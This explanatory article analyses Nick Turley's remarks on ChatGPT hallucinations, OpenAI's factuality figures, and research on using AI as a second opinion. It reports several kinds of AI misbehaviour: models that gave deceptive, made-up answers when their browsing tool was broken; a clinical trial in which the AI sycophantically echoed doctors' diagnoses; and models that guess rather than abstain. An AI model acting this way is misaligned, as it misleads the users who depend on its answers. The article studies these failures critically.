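# Nick Turley on ChatGPT's hallucinations and its use as a second opinion

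## What Nick Turley said about ChatGPT's errors

Nick Turley is a product executive at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He joined in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart, and led ChatGPT from its release that November. By March 2026 about 900 million people were using it every week. In May 2026 Turley moved to lead OpenAI's enterprise products, and Ashley Alexander, who had run the company's health products, took over the consumer side. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future* described the reorganisation. Turley made his best-known remarks about ChatGPT's mistakes in August 2025, when he still led ChatGPT.

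These mistakes are usually called hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) presents as fact. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released in July, one of the two guests, either Turley or the company's research chief Mark Chen, complained that ChatGPT kept failing at wine lists. The guest would ask it to recommend a wine from the list, order that wine, and find that the restaurant had never heard of it.

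On 14 August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, the news site The Verge published *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, a long interview with Turley on its podcast Decoder (unrelated to The Decoder, the site named above). The guest host, Alex Heath, spent most of the conversation on topics other than hallucinations, above all users' anger at losing the older model GPT-4o. Hallucinations came up about three-quarters of the way through and took up two questions.

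### The exchange on Decoder

Heath said he was a journalist who cares about facts, and that hallucinations kept him from using ChatGPT more. He had looked at GPT-5's model card, the report of test results that a developer publishes when it releases a model (OpenAI calls it a system card). He took from it that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. He called that better than before but "not great", and asked whether the rate could ever reach zero.

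The figure came from Heath, and Turley neither confirmed nor corrected it. The next section explains what OpenAI actually measured.

"I used to say no," Turley answered, but he did not go on to say yes. He said he still believed in the plan OpenAI had made on the assumption that errors would persist, which was to build a product that connects a language model to "ground truth". Engineers call this grounding. The model gets access to an outside source, so that its answers can draw on more than its training. For the public that source is web search, which Turley said makes a huge difference. For a business customer it is the company's own data. The term "ground truth" fits a company's sales ledger better than it fits web search, because web pages can be wrong. Turley did not expect the need for grounding to go away, however good the models become.

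He was nonetheless "blown away" by GPT-5's progress on hallucinations. He called both its quick chat version and its slower "thinking" version much better. The comparison is garbled in the printed transcript, but he evidently meant that the chat version improves on GPT-4o and the thinking version on o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. He gave no numbers. He said that "some researchers here", his colleagues at OpenAI, thought strong optimism was justified.

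He then turned from the models to the product, saying there is "a strong discontinuity" between "very reliable" and "100 percent reliable" in how one conceives of it. He didn't elaborate, but simple arithmetic illustrates the point. If someone asks a chatbot twenty questions a day and it gets 99% of them right, they will receive a wrong answer about once every five days. Nothing marks that answer as wrong, so they still need to check any answer that matters. At 99.9% accuracy, they will receive a wrong answer about once every fifty days, still unmarked. Users could stop checking only if accuracy reached 100%, and the product would then no longer need to be designed around users who check.

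Newspapers later picked up Turley's next two sentences. He said he thought OpenAI would continue to advise people to double-check ChatGPT's answers until it is "provably more reliable than a human expert on all domains". He also thought people would continue to use it as "a second opinion, versus necessarily their primary source of fact". A second opinion is ordinarily a judgement that someone seeks to test one they already have. Turley seems to have used "primary source of fact" to mean the place a person goes first and relies on, rather than a primary source in the historian's sense.

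Heath asked whether OpenAI might be able to drop the advice within a year. "I'd like to get there," Turley replied, because he wanted to "run toward" the uses where reliability matters most, such as medical and legal advice. But he would not give a date, because he had learned to make only "eventual statements and one-quarter statements". In between, OpenAI tends to be wrong about exactly what will happen. He was equally confident that OpenAI would eventually solve hallucinations and that it would not do so in the next quarter.

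### Advice to users and a prediction about them

Turley made five claims in a couple of minutes. His claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors is factual, and published tests can support or contradict it. His claim about the discontinuity is a view about product design. The other three, which people tend to confuse, are a piece of advice, a prediction about what users will do, and a forecast about the technology.

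The advice to double-check has an end condition built into it. OpenAI will give it *until* something happens, and once that thing has happened the reason for giving it is gone. Heath plainly heard it this way, since his next question was how soon. The condition is a demanding one. It isn't enough for ChatGPT to be more reliable than experts; somebody has to be able to prove it. Nor is it enough in most fields, because Turley added "not just some domains". On his wording, ChatGPT could be provably better than every tax lawyer alive and OpenAI would still tell people to check its answers, so long as it trailed the experts somewhere else. (Whether anyone could run such a test is a question for later.)

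In another respect the condition is looser than it sounds. Human experts make mistakes, so a model could outperform all of them and still hallucinate occasionally. This is slightly at odds with Turley's remark a moment earlier that the real break comes between very reliable and perfectly reliable. A ChatGPT that only outperforms the experts is still not perfectly reliable, and it is not obvious why users should stop double-checking it at that point. A possible answer is that people already act on a good doctor's advice without demanding perfection, and might reasonably trust software with a better record in the same way. Turley may well have had something like that in mind, but he did not make the argument.

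Turley's remark about second opinions was a prediction of what he thought people would continue doing, with no "until" or "should" in it. It could turn out false if enough people make ChatGPT the first and last place they look, and some of what he said elsewhere in the interview points that way. He listed "informational queries" among the things people have done with ChatGPT since its early days. He also described it as "a new entry point into the internet", able to take over much of what people once did in a browser because it just gives them the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT first and stops at its answer is not using it as a second opinion.

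Because Turley's prediction includes the word "necessarily", he can be read as allowing that ChatGPT is already the main source of fact for some people, and as denying only that this will be true of everyone. Much earlier in the conversation, he said that OpenAI had long been concerned about a world where people become "overly reliant on AI". That remark answered a question about users who grieved for GPT-4o as they would for a lost friend, and did not concern people accepting a system's answers more often than their accuracy justifies.

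Very little of Turley's forecast could ever be shown wrong. "Eventually" has no deadline, and although "not in the next quarter" could be checked at the end of 2025, it was the cautious half of the statement. Turley also never said what would count as solving hallucinations. Heath had asked about a rate of zero, so that is the natural reading, but Turley may have meant the expert standard he had just set out, which a model could meet while still making things up occasionally.

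### The newspaper version

Most people who heard about the interview probably read or heard a shortened version. Telangana Today's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* (2025) is a fair example. The Indian newspaper published it on 17 August under a New Delhi dateline. The headline is an instruction attributed to an "OpenAI executive". The summary beneath it says Turley urged users to treat ChatGPT as a second opinion, and the opening paragraph says the company warned them not to make it their main source of information. On Decoder, Turley said OpenAI would advise double-checking, but he gave no such instruction or warning.

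The article later quotes the prediction word for word, including "I think people are going to continue", so a careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy without the transcript.

Telangana Today printed Turley's remark about double-checking inside quotation marks but changed the wording. It took out both of his "I think"s, changed "you" to "users", and dropped "not just some domains". The meaning mostly survives, since "all domains" is still there, but the changes make Turley sound as if he were stating a policy, when he was thinking aloud about what his company would probably go on doing.

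Other changes matter more. The article describes Turley as "admitting" that GPT-5 makes errors about 10% of the time, but the number came from Heath's question and Turley did not dispute it. Heath had also said that responses *can contain* hallucinations, while the article says the model "gives incorrect responses" at that rate, though a long answer can contain one false detail without being wrong overall. The article also has Turley stressing that 100% reliability is extremely difficult to achieve. That may be true, but his point was that perfect reliability would make for a different product. Turley had described search as a basis for the model's answers, but Telangana Today explained it as a way for users to verify results, which shifts the work from the software to the user.

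None of this is scandalous by the standards of a short news item. The instruction in the headline is even decent advice. But it isn't what Turley said, and anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a position on how people should use ChatGPT needs to know that the firm commitment was to the advice about checking, while the "second opinion" was his guess about the public. (Press summaries were a sore point with him in any case. Later in the same interview he protested that reporters had blown up his court testimony about OpenAI's interest in buying Google's Chrome browser.)

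### What he said in other interviews

Six weeks before he appeared on Decoder, Turley used the phrase "second opinion" on the OpenAI podcast to describe a benefit ChatGPT could offer in medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says AI will not displace doctors* reported that he didn't think ChatGPT would displace doctors, but that it would displace not going to the doctor. It would do so by "democratizing the ability to get a second opinion", something that few patients have or know to ask for. He added that doctors already consult colleagues, and can consult ChatGPT when no colleague is available. On Decoder, by contrast, a second opinion was what people would have to settle for until the product improved. The two uses are compatible, but only the medical use assumes that the patient has, or can get, another opinion to compare with ChatGPT's, and the patients Turley most wanted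 to reach were those without ready access to medical care.

The medical passage also contains his most careful thinking about reliability. He distinguished making a model "really, really good" from proving that it is, because people will not trust it in medicine without that proof. This is probably the source of the word "provably" in the Decoder interview. He named a further task, explaining where the model might not be good, and said that it gets harder as the model improves. Once a system performs at a human level or above, "it's hard to frame exactly where it will fall short". A chatbot's maker can warn people about drug doses if the chatbot often gets them wrong, but if it is rarely wrong about anything in particular, the maker can only tell people to check everything, which few will do.

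Earlier in OpenAI's 2025 episode, the host, Andrew Mayne, mentioned that he had been arguing with ChatGPT. Chen told him not to try it on maths and science, because he wouldn't win, and Turley agreed that a win was "increasingly, very unlikely". This was banter, so it is weak evidence of Turley's views, but it fits the distinction he drew in August between some domains and all of them. He could already believe that ChatGPT was better than most people in certain subjects while still wanting its answers checked in every subject.

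In *Nick Turley*, a podcast interview recorded in August, the day before GPT-5 came out, Turley described to Rachitsky what a personal AI might do for people. He mentioned getting healthy, starting a business, and "having a second opinion on anything", again using the phrase to promote the product.

Turley talked for about an hour on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), released in March, and neither he nor the host brought up hallucinations. He touched on related points only in passing. He said AI agents had succeeded first in programming partly because code can be tested, so people know whether it worked. He expected "a permanent need for high quality, trusted, authoritative content", which ChatGPT could help people find. This is close to his earlier view that the model needs a source outside itself. He also repeated his rule that anything between three months and "eventually" is too hard to forecast,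 though this time he was talking about when new products would arrive.

Elsewhere in the interview, the host said his most high-stakes use of ChatGPT was asking it at three in the morning why his new baby was crying. Turley congratulated him, said every parent he knew found ChatGPT indispensable, and praised it for helping them build confidence, but did not mention double-checking.

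## How often ChatGPT gets facts wrong, and why

Heath's "one in ten" comes from a test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had each model answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. A second language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for minor and major errors.

To check this grader, OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. That makes the grader imprecise for measuring error rates of 5 or 10%, since it disagreed with people far more often than the models seem to have made errors. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. The absolute error rates are still uncertain, but comparisons between models are more reliable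 because the same grader marked all of them.

OpenAI reported two error rates. The claim-level error rate, which OpenAI calls the hallucination rate in its system card, is the share of individual factual claims with a minor or major error. The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one *major* error. The card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows both rates for the quick chat model (gpt-5-main), the slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) and the older models they replaced.

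| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

Turley's claim that both versions of GPT-5 improved on their predecessors is correct by either measure. "One in ten" fits only gpt-5-main, and it could refer to either measure, because 9.6% of claims and 11.6% of answers both round to it. For gpt-5-thinking, the figure is closer to one in twenty.

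Heath also spoke of responses that could contain hallucinations, which would include minor ones. The card doesn't give a rate for answers with an error of any size, but it can be roughly estimated. If gpt-5-main averaged 5.9 correct claims per answer, and those were 90.4% of its claims, it made about 6.5 claims per answer. If each claim independently had a 9.6% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 6.5 were right would be 0.904^6.5, or about 52%, so about 48% of answers would contain some error. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives about 29%.

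The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and dates all wrong, while many everyday questions are too easy to produce any error. This concentrates the errors in fewer answers, so the true share of answers with an error is probably below 48%. It must be at least 11.6%, the share with a major error, and at most about 63%, which is what the figures would give if no answer had more than one wrong claim. "One in ten" is at the very bottom of that range.

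### Why models guess

A model would do less harm if it abstained, by responding "I don't know", than if it gave a wrong answer. OpenAI also tested the GPT-5 models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. A model can answer each question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
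| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The two small models in the bottom rows got about the same number of questions right. The newer one abstained on half the questions, while the older one, o4-mini, almost never abstained and gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as a result. O4-mini would still rank higher on a leaderboard based only on accuracy.

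Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), argued that developers end up with models that guess when they train and select them on tests that give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a model's best guess at a stranger's birthday has a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing has the higher average score whenever it has any chance of being right.

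If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, 75% when it is three points, and 90% when it is nine.

Rescoring the SimpleQA results shows how much this matters. Over 100 questions with a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking would score +15, gpt-5-main −1, gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51. With a three-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking would fall to −65 and gpt-5-thinking-mini, at −56, would overtake it. Both would have done better to say "I don't know" a hundred times. (The rescoring is unfair in one respect, because nobody told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to state it in the instructions, so that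 a model could adjust.)

The argument explains why models guess when they could abstain, but it doesn't show that abstaining makes the remaining answers reliable. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong more often than right, 26 times against 22. That is slightly worse than gpt-5-main, which answered nearly everything. To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong, and no scoring rule can help when the model is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

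Users can push a model into guessing too. In tests reported in the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and checked whether the model tried to answer anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers more readily than earlier models had. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as only an integer, which left no room to say that the image was missing.

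### What search fixes

Turley's answer to all this was grounding, and the GPT-5 card contains a fair test of it. OpenAI ran its reasoning models on prompts from two public benchmarks, with browsing on and off. LongFact's prompts call for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore's call for biographies of notable people. An older model, o3, graded each answer by listing its claims and then checking them on the web in batches of ten. The claim-level error rates below come from two of the card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

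| Test | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped on all three tests, and it helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and places that a model must otherwise have memorised. "A huge difference" is a reasonable description of its effect there. But gpt-5-thinking without browsing also beat o3 with browsing on all three, so OpenAI's changes between the two models helped more than giving o3 browsing did.

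ChatGPT also gets citations wrong when it relies on memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reprints a passage from the journal Nature in which a researcher, Asai, says that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

Later figures support Turley's view that the need for grounding will not go away. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gives the share of ChatGPT answers without errors. Without search, it rose only from 87.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, it rose from 91.2% to 93.9%, so most of the improvement users saw depended on the model being able to look things up.

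Web search reduces factual errors but also introduces new ones. A web page may be out of date. A model can also take last year's figure from a table that includes this year's, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. The answer then looks better sourced than it is, and the reader can find out only by opening the link.

Sometimes the search fails outright. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. Deceptive answers include those in which the model made up information it couldn't find.

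OpenAI's tests would also tend to miss falsehoods that are common online. The grader consults the same web as the model it is grading, so the model may repeat such a falsehood and the grader may mark it correct. None of these tests used a company's own data, which was the other half of Turley's case for grounding. A model can also misread data such as a sales ledger, and the tests don't measure how often that happens.

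### The rates since GPT-5

OpenAI said in its GPT-5.2 launch post that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. It measured this with search on and reasoning effort at maximum, which is not how most people use the model. OpenAI also told readers to double-check answers for anything critical, much as Turley had predicted four months earlier.

In the accompanying system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking more modestly, as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The card also re-measured GPT-5 Thinking, and the results look quite different from August's. Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, gives the new figures as 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. In August they had been 4.5% and 4.8%. (Lyubimova's article is a brief secondary report, though its GPT-5.1 figure matches OpenAI's launch post.)

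The error rate per claim had fallen by three-quarters and the rate per answer had risen by half, for what was nominally the same model. An updated GPT-5 that wrote much longer answers could in principle produce both changes, but more likely OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader, or what it counted as a claim or a major error. Comparing August's figures for GPT-5 with December's for GPT-5.2 also gives opposite results depending on the measure. The error rate per answer rose from 4.8% to 5.8%, while the rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 0.8%.

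The December figures can be compared with one another, and they show less progress than the headline 30% improvement suggests. With search on, the share of answers with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The 30% is measured against GPT-5.1, and the improvement over GPT-5 is about a fifth. Progress looks steadier without search. The blogger stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, repeats Mashable's figures from OpenAI's documentation, which fall from 16.8% to 12.7% to 10.9% over the same three models.

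OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5.2 card that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of claims were wrong in each of five areas, including legal questions and current events. The share of answers with an error can be higher, because an answer can contain many claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, almost one in ten answers containing ten claims will have an error.

In 2026 OpenAI began reporting percentage reductions in errors without the underlying rates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), published in May, reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, reported that on financial, medical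 and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, than with GPT-5.5 Instant. They were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users.

These two reductions can't be multiplied to get an overall one. The GPT-5.5 Instant figure counts claims, the Sol figure counts answers, and OpenAI took them from different sets of prompts. A model can halve its errors on one set and barely improve on another, so the product (32% of 47.5%, or about 15% of errors remaining) would not describe any actual set of questions.

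Shorter answers can also reduce the share of answers that contain an error, because they make fewer claims. OpenAI advertised both updates as giving tighter, more focused answers. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, independently, about 40% of its ten-claim answers will contain an error, compared with about 23% of its five-claim answers. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from shorter answers rather than from the model knowing more, though readers still benefit from getting fewer false statements.

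An example in the GPT-5.5 Instant post also shows how an improved answer can still mislead. A user asks the model to check a solution of √(x + 7) = x − 1. GPT-5.5 Instant starts by calling the work correct. Several lines later it substitutes the solution back into the equation, finds that it fails, locates the mistake and solves the equation correctly. OpenAI presents this as better than the answer from GPT-5.3 Instant, which wrongly concluded that there was no solution. It is better, but someone who read only the first line would have come away with the wrong result.

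OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the results of testing factuality on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the specific error a user had flagged. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. OpenAI warned that these conversations are unusually prone to errors and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

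Such a set can also favor one model unfairly. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones, the second will look far more accurate on the questions the first got wrong, even though they are equally accurate overall. If Sol's users flagged some of these conversations, part of Astra's lead could come from the selection.

OpenAI may have dealt with this, but outsiders cannot always tell from its published methods. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes Stanford AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy on the general problem of developers re-running tests under different conditions to get better scores. They also complained that OpenAI does not always explain its evaluations properly in the Astra card.

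### A test from outside OpenAI

Independent tests avoid some of these problems, but their results also need careful reading. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge without web search. According to figures quoted in the forum thread *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, against 28% for GLM-5.2, an openly licensed model.

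The 86% is GPT-5.5's wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right, not of all the questions it was asked. A model that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly at the other five therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on the other 56 has a rate of 30%, although it gives nearly five times as many false answers. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, which is useful to know, but neither of OpenAI's rates measures the same thing.

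By the same measure on SimpleQA, gpt-5-main gave wrong answers to 87% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 89% for gpt-5-thinking and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use different questions, so the similar figures of 87% and 86% do not show that nothing changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They do suggest that OpenAI's larger models still had a strong tendency to guess well after Kalai and colleagues had explained why models do so.

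## What it means to use ChatGPT as a second opinion

In consecutive sentences, Turley mentioned two ways of using ChatGPT despite its errors, double-checking its answers and treating it as a second opinion. Someone who double-checks asks ChatGPT first and then consults another source, whereas someone who wants a second opinion already has a judgement from elsewhere and takes it to ChatGPT.

A second opinion is useful only if there is a first judgement to test. It also has to be reasonably independent of that judgement, because a copy repeats the original's mistakes. And when the two disagree, the person needs some way to work out which is right.

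How much a second opinion helps depends on how well the patient settles disagreements. If a doctor is wrong in 15% of cases and ChatGPT in 5% (both figures are invented), and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases and exactly one of them in 18.5%. A patient who could always tell which was right would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagreed would raise that to 10%, twice the error rate of always believing ChatGPT. To do better than ChatGPT alone, the patient has to settle more than 77% of the disagreements correctly.

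### Three ways of asking

Asking ChatGPT about a doctor's diagnosis is the use closest to an ordinary second opinion. If ChatGPT disagrees, the patient can go back to the doctor, ask what rules out the alternative, or request another test. Whether ChatGPT's answer is independent depends on how the patient asks. "My doctor thinks it's gout, is that right?" gives the model an answer to agree with. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports tests of this effect on models from several developers, including OpenAI, using published hospital cases. After a clinician shared a diagnosis or plan, the models' own recommendations could change, sometimes for the better and sometimes harmfully.

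A person with no doctor who asks ChatGPT about the same swollen toe is getting a first opinion. It may be a good one, and it may be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise get no advice, which was Turley's point about people who never see a doctor. But it can only check the person's own hunch. Asking again in a new chat helps only a little. A different answer is a useful sign of uncertainty, but the model has the same gaps in its knowledge in both chats. If the person later sees a pharmacist or a nurse, the professional gives the second opinion.

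The third case is someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT and then compares it with a web page that ChatGPT drew on. The page isn't independent of the answer, so if the page is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. The comparison can catch misreadings, and it settles them immediately. If the page gives a dose of 40 mg and ChatGPT gave 400 mg, ChatGPT misread the page. This is closer to proofreading than to a second opinion, but it is worth doing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could make people rely on a model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. To test the fact itself, the reader needs a source that ChatGPT didn't use, preferably one that didn't copy from the same place.

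### Asking before or after forming a view

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 doctors could consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

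| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The 75% is the second group's score before they saw the AI's view. The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median.)

The AI helped whether doctors consulted it first or second, and the three-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

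This is weak evidence for asking ChatGPT first, because the AI outscored the doctors, and anything that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong answers, so the trial can't show which order protects people better when the AI is mistaken. Even good advice sometimes lowered scores. Among the doctors who consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Neither group beat the AI working alone, as it might have if the doctors had been good at telling when to overrule it.

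The trial also found that the AI's second opinion often repeated part of the doctor's own. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it wasn't doing so. In a sample of cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen the doctor's answers, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. Everett and colleagues linked this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

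A patient can reduce this risk by describing the symptoms and test results in a new chat and leaving out the doctor's conclusion, so that ChatGPT's answer isn't based on it. The patient can then share the diagnosis and ask about the differences.

The case for forming a view first is stronger when the AI may be wrong, but doing so has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool to help them read X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more stubborn in general, rather than better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

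Researchers call rejecting correct advice under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of the goal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. The evidence from radiologists suggests that changing the order mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The better order then depends on whether the person or the AI is right more often, which a layperson asking about an unfamiliar subject may not know.

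Confidence complicates this further. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. With only 27 participants, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But it fits a broader pattern that *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work: people often discount advice that lies far from their initial judgement. That is awkward for second opinions, which are worth most when they differ from the first. (The same review mentions clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it, so the pattern isn't universal.)

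The closest experiment to reading ChatGPT's answer and then opening its source is about shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products on a five-point scale. Participants saw each product's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or a few of the reviews, and then whichever they hadn't seen. The researchers rewrote the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so the two sources sometimes conflicted.

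The AI summary shifted people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews and 0.4 points when they saw it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This is encouraging for double-checking, because people who went on to read the reviews revised the opinion the summary had given them. People who read only the summary don't get that correction, and participants were poor judges of how much the summary had swayed them. It influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. The experiment measured influence and not accuracy, since opinions of a dog leash have no right answer.

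### Very reliable and fully reliable

Turley told Heath that a very reliable product differs sharply from a perfectly reliable one. This is partly because the number of unnoticed errors depends on how much people check as well as how often the model is wrong.

A more accurate system can leave more errors unnoticed if its users check it less. In a hypothetical example, one system makes 10 errors in 100 answers. Its users don't trust it, so they check 80 of the answers, chosen at random, and catch every error in those. On average, they catch 8 errors and miss 2. A better system makes only 3 errors in 100 answers, but its users miss all 3 because they trust it so much that they check nothing.

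If the error rate is *e* and people check a share *c* of the answers, the share of answers with an unnoticed error is *e*(1 − *c*). Users of the better system would still have to check at least a third of its answers to have no more than 2 unnoticed errors per 100 answers. This assumes random checks, whereas real people check what looks odd or matters most. That is sensible, but it leaves the plausible errors in place.

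The second group isn't necessarily worse off. They have one more false belief per hundred answers, but they do eighty fewer checks. If a check takes two minutes, finding one error takes about 20 minutes of checking at a 10% error rate, 67 minutes at 3%, and 33 hours at 0.1%. Checking for 33 hours isn't worthwhile to avoid one wrong restaurant opening time, but it might be for a drug dose or a filing deadline.

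For any particular use, checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough, even if they still happen. The sharp break Turley describes between very reliable and 100 percent reliable appears only when one product has to serve every use, from opening times to drug doses.

### When the advice could end

Turley would drop the advice to double-check ChatGPT only once it was "provably more reliable than a human expert on all domains", a standard lower than perfection. Each part of that phrase is open to interpretation.

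Showing that a model is "provably" reliable requires a test, and the test has to be large if the model rarely makes mistakes. If a model answers *n* representative questions without an error, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the error rate in one domain is below 1% therefore takes 300 correct answers in a row, and 0.1% takes 3,000. Somebody also has to know the right answers, which becomes a problem when the model is better than the people who write the answer key.

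*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of them right at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web search, it got 46 right and wrongly rejected two as impossible.

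The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after the experts corrected these, Astra's answers were right in every case. This is a good example of a second opinion because the experts had already solved the problems, Astra reached its answers without their solutions, and the experts could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation. But the researchers found these errors only because the answers differed. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the researchers would have marked Astra's answer correct.

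"A human expert" could mean an average practitioner or the best in the world, working with or without time pressure, colleagues and a library. GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial, but the doctors had an hour for up to six written cases and could not examine a patient. The physics problems came from leading specialists, but no single physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of them.

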